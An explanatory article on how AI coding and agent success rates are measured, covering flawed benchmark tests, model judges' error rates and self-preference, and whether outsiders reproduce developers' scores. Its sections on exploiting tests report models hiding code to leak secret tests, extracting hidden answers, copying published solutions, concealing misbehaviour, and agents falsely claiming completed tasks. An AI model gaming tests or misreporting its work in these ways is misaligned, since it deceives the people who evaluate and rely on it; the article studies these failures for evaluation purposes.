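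A session counted as at least a partial success if the first classifier labeled it "succeeded" or "partially succeeded", and as a judged success only if the label was "succeeded". A verified success also required at least one hard signal.

Among users rated intermediate or better, 91–92% of sessions met the loosest of these definitions and 28–33% met the strictest. About 60% met the loosest but not the strictest. In those sessions, the user had achieved something, but either they hadn't fully reached the goal or the transcript contained no hard evidence that they had.

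The definition also changes how much users seem to differ. Novices reached verified success about half as often as the others, but on the loosest measure they succeeded 77% of the time, only about a sixth less often than the others. Someone could cite the first comparison to argue that expertise matters a great deal, or the second to argue that it doesn't.

A stricter definition of success isn't necessarily more accurate, because verified success depends partly on what people leave in the transcript. In sessions that produced code, managers had a slightly higher rate of verified success than software engineers. Anthropic suggests that this may be partly because managers are more likely to tell Claude when they get what they asked for. An engineer who uses the code without saying that it worked could have done just as well.

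Work that doesn't produce code, such as planning a change, is also less likely to end with a passing test, but this explains only a little of the low rate. People in software occupations reached verified success in about 30% of all their sessions and 34% of those that produced code.

Leaving out the 7.7% of sessions with no clear goal was reasonable, since nobody can judge whether they succeeded, but it raised the rates slightly. If these sessions counted as failures and were equally common at every level of expertise, the 91–92% would drop to about 84–85% and the 28–33% to about 26–30%.

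Anthropic checked its classifiers' labels against telemetry, the automatic record of what happened in a session, and against the labels of a strong reference model. The telemetry showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code. The reference model's labels matched the classifiers' in the majority of sessions.

The telemetry check is good evidence that a classifier can identify the kind of work being done, but weaker evidence about success, because a record of changed lines doesn't show whether the change was right. Agreement with another model is also limited evidence, since both models read the same transcript and could be misled by the same false claim that a bug was fixed. Neither check included data on whether people kept the code, and Anthropic acknowledged that it could not measure such real-world outcomes.

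These rates are not directly comparable with the 76% for open-ended tasks inside Anthropic, because the users and tasks were different. But the study shows that a success rate from transcripts is hard to interpret unless readers know how much evidence a session needed to count as a success.

### Tests that reject correct work

The automated grader in METR's study was too lenient. Graders can also be too strict, and OpenAI has twice found this problem on a large scale in benchmarks it had recommended.

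OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove faulty tasks from an older benchmark. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) reports an audit of 138 of those 500, the ones that OpenAI's model o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 separate runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported.

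They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests required specific details of the solution that the description didn't mention. In one such task, a model had to make a diagram tool read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data it handles. The tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", but the description didn't mention that name, so a correct solution that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that nobody had asked for. For example, one description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests covered three. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

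OpenAI deliberately audited tasks that were hard to pass, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It represents about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. If those were impossible and all the others were sound, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The best models had reached 80.9% by then, so the tests may have caused a large part of the remaining failures.

But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. One of them needed a setting called "edit_only", which the task description didn't explicitly require. The model's written reasoning showed that it had learned the setting from a later version of the software. An overly strict test can therefore fail a model that solves the problem differently and pass one that has memorised the published solution.

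METR's study seems to contradict OpenAI's audit. Of 27 tasks where a change had failed the tests, METR found only one where a maintainer would have accepted it. The difference may have several causes. OpenAI selected tasks that a model had repeatedly failed, which is where faulty tests are most likely to turn up. OpenAI also asked whether a test could reject a correct solution, while METR asked whether it had done so. METR's count therefore leaves out faulty tests where the rejected solution was wrong anyway. METR's sample was small, and one in 27 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%.

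In February, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. In July it withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter first examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as potentially broken. OpenAI then had these reviewed in two ways:

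- AI agents investigated each task with access to its code, and a researcher made the final judgement. This process identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
- Five experienced engineers reviewed each task and formed a view before they saw the automatic analysis. They identified 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%. The true share could be higher, because neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

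The faults affected scores in both directions. Some tests were too strict, and some descriptions left out requirements that the tests enforced, so correct work could fail. Other tests barely checked the feature that the model had to build, so incomplete work could pass. The engineers named this last fault, which makes models look better than they are, as the main problem in 9.4% of all the tasks, while the agents did so in only 4.1%. This was the largest disagreement between the two reviews.

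The scores suggest that models passed many broken tasks. If 30% of the tasks were broken and none of those could be passed, no model could score above 70%. Yet the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so at least 10 points must have come from broken tasks. A model could pass a broken task because the tests were too lenient, because it guessed an unstated requirement or because it had access to the solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

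Errors in opposite directions may partly cancel out in an average but still distort a comparison between models. A model that often leaves work unfinished will score too high if the tests are lenient, and one that finishes the work in an unusual way will score too low if they are strict. The two models could get the same score even if one was clearly more useful.

### The number of attempts

The definition of success also includes the number of attempts, k. The gap between pass@k (at least one attempt succeeds) and pass^k (every attempt succeeds) grows quickly as k increases. If a model has a 60% chance of succeeding on each of eight independent attempts, its pass@8 is 1 − 0.4^8, or 99.9%, and its pass^8 is 0.6^8, or 1.7%. A developer could therefore correctly report 99.9%, 60% or 1.7% for the same model.

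Real attempts are rarely independent, because some tasks suit a model better than others. Suppose a model solves half of the tasks every time and the other half 20% of the time. Its average is still 60%, but it succeeds at least once in eight attempts on 92% of tasks and in all eight on 50%. A reader can't work out the rate for repeated attempts from the average alone, so the developer has to measure it.

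A high rate for "at least one success" is useful only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded. That is easy for a bug with a reliable test, since a program can try all eight fixes and keep one that passes. On an open-ended task, such as diagnosing why a network slows down, the engineer would have eight plausible explanations to investigate. If she couldn't tell which was correct and picked one at random, she would be right 60% of the time, the same as if she had asked once.

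A model should be more likely to succeed on a second attempt if a maintainer has explained what was wrong with its first code change, because the feedback gives it new information. METR suggested that a future study could compare how long people and AI agents take to produce a finished change, including rounds of review. This would be closer to how projects work, but the result would also depend on how helpful the reviewers were.

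### Partial credit, time limits and human help

Developers can give partial credit by averaging how much of each task the model completed, or by counting every task on which it passed some threshold. These methods can give very different results. A model that completed 80% of every task would average 80% but have a completion rate of zero.

METR's ratings show that partial credit would have made some difference in its study, but most of the rejected changes would still have fallen short. Around 35% of all AI attempts passed the tests but failed the maintainers' review. Only about a third of those were at least 80% of the way to acceptance, assuming the maintainers gave at least 80% to everything they accepted. Maintainers rated human-written changes much higher, at about 90% on average, so many of the rejections of human-written changes were probably over small points on which reviewers differ.

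How much credit unfinished work deserves depends on how long it would take to finish. In the 2025 study, METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to repair each change that passed the tests. The original developers had needed about 1.3 hours per task. If these rough estimates are right, a change that counted as a failure could still have saved someone a good part of the work. It would be much less useful to a company that wanted the agent to work unsupervised, because nobody would be there to repair it.

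Time limits can have a similar effect. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that trains an AI model. METR randomly assigned them to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Runs with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that runs with Opus 4.6 reached in eight.

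Suppose a run counted as a success if it reached this level of performance. With an eight-hour limit, typical runs with both models would succeed, and the two would look equally good. With a five-hour limit, a typical run with Fable 5 would succeed and one with Opus 4.6 would fail. With a four-hour limit, both would fail. The pilot covered a single task, so the exact times may not apply to other work, but any success rate with a deadline, and any comparison based on it, depends on the deadline chosen. A developer can avoid this problem by reporting how performance rises with time.

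The results of METR's pilot depended partly on the people taking part, and the same is true of the Claude Code sessions. Anthropic estimated that users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do in a session, while Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. The user's contribution mattered most when something went wrong. In sessions that ran into trouble, experts reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices.

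A developer can reduce the effect of human help by counting a session as a failure if the user had to correct the model. Anthropic did this for the 76% figure. But the rule doesn't exclude help that comes before any mistake. An engineer who begins by naming the likely cause of a crash has done part of the work, yet the session can still count as a success. Benchmarks are stricter about human help because the model usually works alone from a written description.

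### Runs that exploit the test

A model can pass a test without doing the task. It might find the hidden answer or exploit a bug in the grader. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that AI researchers have long known of this problem, which they call reward hacking when it occurs in training. The developer has to decide whether to treat such runs as successful, failed or invalid.

Deciding how to count cheating can matter more than any other part of the definition. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task ruled out. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected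 answer.

METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways. This horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model can complete half the time.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

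The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. One reason is that METR has few very long tasks. By its own estimate, only 31 of the 228 tasks it had in January would take a person eight hours or more. A strong model's estimate depends heavily on these tasks, so a few disputed runs can change it a lot. In a progress report, also from June, METR (2026) says that agents had cheated in some of their apparently successful runs on long tasks.

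METR's standard method is to count cheating as failure. This makes sense for anyone who wants to know whether the model will do the work, since a program that reveals the answer to a test doesn't solve the user's problem. But it may underestimate what the model can do, because a model that took a shortcut might also have succeeded by legitimate means. Counting the cheating runs as successes credits the model with work it never did. Leaving them out here left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the upper limit of the interval is more than 11,000 hours.

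METR considered none of the three estimates robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark results from OpenAI to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. It also warned that the amount of cheating can depend on the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks, so another tester could get a different rate from the same model.

All three calculations also depend on catching the cheating, since a cheating run that nobody flags counts as an ordinary success. In its 2025 study, METR removed several runs in which the agent had found the human solution online, and checked the other runs on those tasks by hand for more. A company that grades thousands of sessions can't check each one that closely.

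Open-ended tasks often have no test to exploit, but a model can still claim to have fixed something it hasn't. METR noted that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to conceal its misbehaviour. A grader that sees only the transcript may have to rely mostly on the model's own account of what it did.

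## What changes when the developer does the scoring?

Even if nobody disputes a developer's tasks or its definition of success, the success rate can be wrong because graders make mistakes. A test program makes the same mistakes whoever runs it, but when the grader is someone the developer pays or a model it trained, the mistakes may favour the developer.

### From the reported rate to the true rate

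A grader can reject a real success or accept a real failure. Its sensitivity, *s*, is the share of real successes that it marks as successes. Its false-positive rate, *f*, is the share of real failures that it marks as successes. If the true success rate is *p*, the reported rate *r* is

*r* = *p*·*s* + (1 − *p*)·*f*

The first term covers the successes that the grader recognised, and the second covers the failures that it let through. Solving for *p* gives

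*p* = (*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Epidemiologists use this formula, the Rogan–Gladen correction, to estimate how common a disease is from a test that sometimes gives the wrong result.

Anthropic reports a 76% success rate on open-ended tasks but hasn't published its judge's error rates, so the ones used here are invented. If the judge passed 95% of real successes and 30% of real failures, the true success rate would be (0.76 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30), or about 71%. Out of 100 sessions, the judge would have passed about 67 of the 71 real successes and 9 of the 29 real failures.

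The judge's 30% false-positive rate inflates the result by only 5 points here, because the model is fairly successful and leaves few failures that the judge could mistake for successes. The same judge would inflate a low success rate far more. If a model succeeded on 10% of tasks, its measured success rate would be almost 37%.

A judge's mistakes can also make the reported rate too low. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that wrongly passed failures and wrongly failed successes cancel out when the true success rate equals *f* / (*f* + 1 − *s*), where *f* is the judge's false-positive rate and *s* is its sensitivity. The reported rate is too high when the true rate is below that point and too low when it is above. In their example, the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 30%, which puts the crossover at 75%,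 so a reported 76% from that judge would be almost exactly right.

### What the earlier figure adds

Anthropic's reported rate was about 26% six months earlier, which limits how lenient the judge can have been. Even if the model had failed every task, the judge would have reported a rate of *f*. So if the judge's error rates stayed constant, *f* can't be more than about 26%, and the 30% in the example was too high. The lowest true rate that fits both figures is about 68% (0.50 / 0.74), with *f* at 26% and *s* at 100%.

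Constant error rates would also make the improvement look smaller than it was. The true rise is the reported rise divided by (*s* − *f*). Because (*s* − *f*) is never more than 1, a reported rise of 50 points would mean a true rise of at least 50.

This illustration fails if the judge, its errors or the mix of tasks changed between the two months. Anthropic did not say which Claude model acted as the judge, or whether the same one graded both months. Suppose the judge's sensitivity stayed at 95% while its false-positive rate rose from 10% to 40%. The true success rate would then have risen from about 19% to 65%, which is below the supposed minimum. To produce the whole increase without any improvement in the model, the false-positive rate would have had to rise from 10% to about 72%, which is hard to believe, though a smaller rise is plausible.

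A judge's error rates can change even if the developer never changes the judge, because a newer model may describe a failed fix more convincingly than an older one did. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured how well the same judge graded answers from two models, using *s* − *f*, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3. In the worst case, correcting both models' results with the same pair of error rates made the weaker model look like the better one, with high apparent confidence.

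*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) also points out that a judge's error rates can depend on the records it reads, so rates measured on one agent can't in general be applied to another.

### How often model judges are wrong

Measured error rates vary enormously with the task. Three studies report enough to calculate both rates.

In *CheckerBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5 agreed with the majority verdict of three people on 92.7% of 600 narrow yes-or-no questions about software. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of items from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar, and tested it on 164 pairs. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), models checked feedback on 366 faulty programs from high schools. They recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

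The last column below shows what a reported 76% would mean if the judge had these error rates.

| Source of error rates | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | True rate behind a reported 76% |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* | 87% | 3% | 87% |
| *CheckerBench* | 94% | 9% | 79% |
| Invented example | 95% | 30% | 71% |
| *Beyond Consensus* | over 96% | over 75% | 5% or less |

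None of these judges graded sessions like Anthropic's, so we can't tell from the table which row is closest to Anthropic's case. If the errors were constant, the earlier figure of 26% rules out the last row. The rows differ so much that knowing a model did the grading isn't enough to judge how accurate a result is, and a careful judge may well make a developer's result look too low.

Judges also have to detect agents' false claims of success. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied customer-service agents whose work was recorded in a database, so a program could check whether a refund or booking existed. When agents failed at airline and retail tasks, they falsely claimed success 45–47% of the time.

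Advani then asked five model judges to tell these false claims from real successes. A judge guessing at random would rate the false claim as more suspicious than the real success in half of all pairs. No combination of judge and instructions got above 65%, even when the judge had the full specification of the task. Confident phrases in a record raised the judges' completion scores by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, whether or not the agent had done the work. A simple classifier trained on word frequencies reached 83%, so the records contained useful clues.

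The judges in that study included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and current models may do better. Coding sessions also tend to contain firmer evidence than customer-service chats, such as test output or a complaint from the engineer. But length is a problem in coding too. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared model judges with people on 200 records of coding agents. The judges agreed well with people on specific checks, such as whether an agent had damaged its environment, but struggled to decide whether it had followed its instructions, because this meant tracking every action through a long log. Scoring an open-ended session requires the same kind of judgment.

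A model used as a judge can flag a fault that doesn't affect the score. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) reviewed a food-ordering agent in use at a coffee brand. In 220 test conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug 125 times, but the automatic check passed every conversation. The check failed a conversation only if the agent crashed or broke a fixed rule, and nobody had connected it to the judge's scores. This is a small study by a vendor, but it shows that the error rate depends on the whole grading process, not just the judge model.

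### Models that judge their own family

A further complication is that Anthropic's judge graded another Claude model's work, which could have biased its scores. To measure this bias, researchers have to separate favouritism from quality, since a good model may be right to rank its own answers highly.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer the same 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model had written them. The researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave that answer. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by an average of 1.22 places. The difference was 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.97 for Claude Opus 5.

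Hiding the names did almost nothing to stop judges from favouring their own answers. On a subset of the questions, the average advantage was 1.24 places with the names hidden and 1.15 with them shown. The judges apparently respond to something in the answers, such as style or the choice of evidence, so a developer can't remove the bias by hiding the names. Judges also favoured answers from their own model family by about the same amount, although that average includes each judge's own answers.

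Ansari and colleagues also had the judges score every answer from 0 to 5, and the results were mixed. Gemini 3.7 Flash gave its own answers 0.67 points more than the other judges did, while GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own 0.75 points less. The two Claude models were close to neutral, at +0.02 and −0.09. Judging whether a single session succeeded is more like scoring an answer than ranking several, so the study gives more reason to distrust a model's verdict on which company's product is best than to assume that Claude inflated the 76%. Doctors had not finished checking the answers, so it isn't clear which judges were right.

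Results from other studies differ on how general the problem is. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested judges that scored medical answers against detailed criteria. The small model Gemma-4B overrated itself by almost 11 points, whereas Llama models showed no strong preference for their own family. The bias was comparatively low for criteria about following instructions, which are easier to verify. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong pattern of judges favouring their own families, except when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only judge.

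Length matters as well. Ansari and colleagues found that an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, even after they accounted for which model wrote it. Some of the longer answers were probably better, but the effect is large enough that a developer could raise its score by making its model wordier.

Better judges reduce such biases but don't remove them. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested whether judges changed their verdicts when two answers swapped places. The smallest judge did so 32% of the time, and MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger judges, did so 14.7% of the time. A majority vote among several judges helped little because they tended to make the same mistakes.

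### What it takes to correct the score

To estimate *s* and *f* for the Rogan–Gladen formula, a developer needs people to grade a sample of the same work. The sample has to be fairly large. Suppose people check 200 randomly chosen sessions and find that the judge has the error rates from the invented example, 95% and 30%. The corrected rate is 71%, but its margin of error is almost 7 points, even if the judge has graded an unlimited number of other sessions. With a margin that wide, the developer can't show that the reported 76% was too high.

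If the developer ignored the judge and reported the share of those 200 sessions that people marked as successes, the margin would be slightly smaller, about 6 points. Lee and colleagues found the same thing with real data when they tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena. None was accurate enough for the corrected score to beat human grading with the same number of human labels. On an easier benchmark, a model judge was accurate enough. Fiedler found that a poor judge does less harm to methods that combine the human and model verdicts more efficiently, but these methods need separate human labels for each model.

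A developer that wants a reliable trend should therefore have people grade sessions from both months, mixed together so that the graders don't know which are recent. For Anthropic, grading 200 sessions from each month would give a margin of error of around 9 points on the difference, which is far smaller than a rise of 50 points.

### Expert graders disagree too

The correction assumes that the human verdict is correct. This is doubtful for open-ended work, as OpenAI found when it built GDPval, a benchmark of office work from 44 occupations.

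For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals with an average of 14 years' experience write tasks based on their own work. For 220 of these tasks, experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a human professional's and picked the better one or called a tie. The comparisons were blinded, meaning the graders weren't told whose work they were grading, because someone who hopes for a result may see it in a borderline case. Medical trials often blind the people who assess patients for the same reason.

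The blinding was incomplete. OpenAI removed the models' names from the files but left the style and content alone, so some of the work could still be identified. OpenAI's models used a lot of dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. Claude Opus 4.1, a rival's model, still scored highest, with work rated at least as good as the human's in 47.6% of comparisons. This is some evidence that the graders weren't trying to please OpenAI, but it doesn't prove that the grading was fair.

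Two experts who graded the same work agreed 70.8% of the time, counting a tie as half, compared with the 50% expected from tossing coins. If every comparison has one right answer and graders make mistakes independently, each grader is right about 82% of the time. Alternatively, many comparisons may have no right answer, since experts may reasonably care about different things.

OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5. The grader agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, which is close to the human figure, and under the same assumptions it would be right about 74% of the time. But it agreed with the experts less often when it graded work from OpenAI's more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues linked this to models' tendency to favour their own output, and they didn't consider the grader a full substitute for experts.

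The automated grader is attractive because expert grading is slow. Each expert comparison took more than an hour, and OpenAI collected nine for every task and model. For 220 tasks, that comes to about 2,000 hours per model, unless the experts saved time by comparing several models at once. A developer that releases a model every two months will be tempted to use the automated grader, even though it is least reliable on that developer's own best models.

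Most human grading inside a company isn't blinded. An engineer who tries out the new model knows which model it is, and probably knows the people who built it.

### Checking only the failures

Even if a grader judges each answer carefully, choosing which verdicts to recheck can bias the success rate. Suppose a model actually succeeds on 60 of 100 tasks. The grader wrongly rejects 6 good answers and wrongly accepts 6 bad ones, so the reported rate is also 60%. If reviewers then recheck only the 40 apparent failures and fix every mistake, the reported rate rises to 66%. If they recheck only the 60 apparent successes, it falls to 54%. In both cases, they correct half of the wrong verdicts but make the reported rate less accurate.

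Developers can end up checking a model's failures more closely than its successes without any bad motive. When a strong model gets a question wrong, people naturally wonder whether the question is faulty, but they are less likely to do so when the model gets it right. Engineers also investigate failures because they want to fix them.

This can happen even when no developer is involved in the grading, as a recent physics benchmark shows. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from physicists. It asked for numerical answers so that a program, rather than a model judge, could compare them with the experts' solutions. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, but its first score was lower because several more of its answers had been marked wrong. When the researchers consulted the experts about those answers, they found subtle errors in the experts'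 own solutions, and the corrected solution matched Astra's answer in each case.

The paper describes no similar review of the answers first marked right. After the final runs, the researchers also found two questions with unclear conventions and accepted the alternatives the models had used, which could only raise scores. If Astra had been marked wrong on both, it would have scored 47 out of 50.

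The one-sided check probably did little harm in this case. A wrong answer could pass only if the expert and the model made errors that led to the same number, and the numbers were hard to guess. This could happen if both relied on the same faulty formula in the literature, or if the expert had used an AI model to work out the solution, as some did. But it should be rare, and the corrections fixed real mistakes, so the 98% is likely to be close to the true rate for these 50 problems.

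The same habit would matter much more on open-ended tasks, where a bad answer can pass because there is no reference answer to check it against. For example, a plausible but wrong diagnosis of a slow network could go unchallenged for months.

Rechecking only the responses where a person and a model judge disagree can also make the judge seem more accurate than it is. For *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), researchers labelled 138 responses by hand before seeing the judge's labels, then reviewed every disagreement. The final agreement was 94%. The review could only raise that figure, because it skipped the responses where the two agreed, including any that both had got wrong.

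Some researchers check for scoring errors that would inflate their own results. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) used a model judge to decide whether reported security flaws matched known ones. The researchers verified every match the judge accepted and found one mistake. In a random sample of 50 findings, the judge made two mistakes, both times rejecting a real match. Their results were therefore more likely to be slightly too low than too high.

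### A developer that lowered its own score

Developers sometimes revise their own results. In March 2026, Anthropic revised the results of Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, which tests whether models can find obscure information on the web. An improved search for cheating had found answers that the model reached in unintended ways.

The search found three more such answers from the model working alone. Anthropic marked all three wrong without rerunning the questions, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. The search also found eleven such answers from several agents working together. Anthropic blocked the leaked material and reran those questions. The agents still got eight right, and their score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had lowered another of the model's scores from 53.1% to 53.0% for similar reasons.

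Marking the three answers wrong was the harsher method, since the model might well have solved some of them without cheating. Anthropic applied it only to the highest-scoring single-agent setup, so the other single-agent results may still include a few runs in which the model cheated. The checks also covered only apparent successes, so they could lower the scores but not raise them.

The corrections each lowered Anthropic's score by a quarter of a point and didn't change anyone's view of the model. They are good evidence that someone at the company keeps looking for errors after publishing a result, and that the company will report small ones. They don't show whether a developer would be as open about a 10-point error in a headline figure.

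### The case for letting developers score themselves

The BrowseComp case also supports one of the best arguments for self-scoring, which is that the developer has the full records of what its model did. Anthropic could find the cheating because it had those records. An outsider who saw only the final answers would have marked them correct. A developer can also recheck old records when it learns of a new way to cheat.

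Another advantage of developer scoring is that an engineer who gave Claude a problem knows better than any outside expert whether the fix worked, and whether it still worked a week later. But this helps only if the grading uses that knowledge, and a model judge has access only to the transcript.

Cost is a good reason not to have experts grade every session, but a large AI company can afford to have them grade a sample. At an hour each, 200 sessions would take one person five weeks. An outside auditor could grade the same sample if the company allowed it.

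Finally, developers risk their reputations if they inflate scores. Customers try the models themselves, and rivals and researchers rerun public benchmarks, so a badly inflated score would probably be discovered. This is a good reason to believe that developers rarely invent results on public tests. The risk of exposure is lower for a success rate on internal sessions, because nobody outside the company has the sessions or can tell from the published number whether the judge was lenient. Even an honest developer might not know that its judge passes a third of all failures if it has never had people check the judge's decisions.

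## When outsiders repeat a developer's test, do they get the same score?

Outsiders usually get about the same score as the developer on public tests with fixed answers. On agentic tasks, where a model works through many steps with tools, their scores often differ from the developer's by 10 points or more, usually because they ran the test differently.

### Agreement on a science test

The best evidence in developers' favour comes from GPQA Diamond, a public set of 198 hard multiple-choice science questions. Epoch AI took the best-performing model it had tested from each of eight developers and compared the published score with its own.

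| Model | Published score | Score in rerun | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 2.7 |
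| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | 2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. It also found no sign that developers had asked each question many times and submitted the most common answer, which would raise a score. Mistral hadn't published a GPQA result, so its figure in the table comes from an outside evaluator whose result the company endorsed. The other seven figures are the developers' own.

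For a single model, the comparison can detect only large gaps. The standard errors are 2 to 3.2 points, so a difference must exceed roughly 4 to 6 points to be statistically significant. If a developer had inflated its score by 4 points, the comparison would have detected it only about a third of the time.

Averaging the seven first-party results gives a more sensitive test. On average, they are 1.1 points higher than the reruns, with a standard error of about 1.0 if the errors are independent. This is compatible with no inflation or with average inflation of up to 3 points.

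The real uncertainty is probably smaller than the standard errors suggest. They are about as large as you'd expect from drawing 198 questions at random, but the developers and Epoch AI used the same questions, so much of that error should cancel out when their scores are compared. The developers' scores may therefore really be about a point higher than Epoch AI's. A developer could get a higher score without being dishonest, because it knows which prompt and settings suit its model.

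The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates AI models, has reproduced scores that developers reported for some newer models. One was the GPQA Diamond score that the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported for V4 Pro in spring 2026. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), it also reproduced the scores that Z.ai, another Chinese developer, reported on GPQA Diamond and a mathematics competition.

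But CAISI ran these comparisons to check its own set-up. An evaluator is more likely to look for a mistake when its score is too low than when it matches the developer's. Epoch AI says that evaluators of open models often have to experiment until they can replicate known scores. Agreement reached this way shows that the developer's score is attainable, but it is weaker evidence than a single rerun with settings chosen in advance.

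### How rarely two parties report the same test

Most results have no second score from another party to compare them with. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined public results from leaderboards, papers and developers' announcements. By June 2026, the collection held 101,843 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, and that party was usually an outsider, such as the operator of a leaderboard.

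When several organisations reported the same metric for the same model, their scores often differed. Reuel and colleagues found 181 such cases, and in 94 of them (51.9%) the scores differed by more than their 5% threshold. They report a much lower figure, 7.2%, for all pairs with more than one reporting party, probably because most of those pairs have no two scores on the same metric.

The 51.9% doesn't show whose score was higher, and it includes disagreements between outsiders, so it isn't evidence that developers inflate their scores in half of all cases. In the database, for example, Llama 3.2 scores 20.9% on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro according to Hugging Face and 61.8% according to Arcadia Impact, neither of which developed the model. They may have tested different sizes of it. Reuel and colleagues also warn that their software can confuse benchmarks with similar names, which would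 make scores seem to disagree more than they do.

Their threshold also doesn't account for chance. When Epoch AI ran the model gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond with various prompts and sampling settings, the score ranged from 74% to 80%. Scores varied by about as much between runs with the same prompt and settings, because the test has only 198 questions.

Outsiders often lack the information they need to repeat a test exactly. Reuel and colleagues searched a database of reported results for basic settings, such as the maximum length of the model's answer, and found that at least one was missing for 96.5% of results. In 180 cases where both a developer and an outsider reported a score, the developers' entries contained none of these settings, and the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them on average. Some developers may have published their settings in documents that the database doesn't cover.

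Developers' reports seldom include outside tests. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examined a random sample of 40 technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Only eight reports contained any third-party evaluation. The other 32 gave readers only the developer's results, though outsiders may have tested many of the models later. Language models classified the reports and no person has checked their work, but the two main models agreed fairly well on this item.

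Türkoğlu also found that 22 of the 40 reports copied at least some of their comparison scores from elsewhere, so a score that appears in two places may have been measured only once. For example, *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Google both listed 75.4% for Claude Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, but Google had copied the number from Anthropic's announcement. Meta's table listed 68.3% for the same model.

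A developer's own score can also be lower than an outsider's. Marie found that Anthropic listed 26.9% for its own Opus 5 on AutomationBench, while its rival Meta listed 50.3% for the same model. Meta also listed a much higher score than Anthropic did for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (46.7% against 19.6%), so the two companies probably used different versions of the test or different settings. Both companies' tables put Opus 5 ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, which shows that a ranking can stay the same even when a change in the test makes the scores impossible to compare.

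### Why a rerun gives a different score

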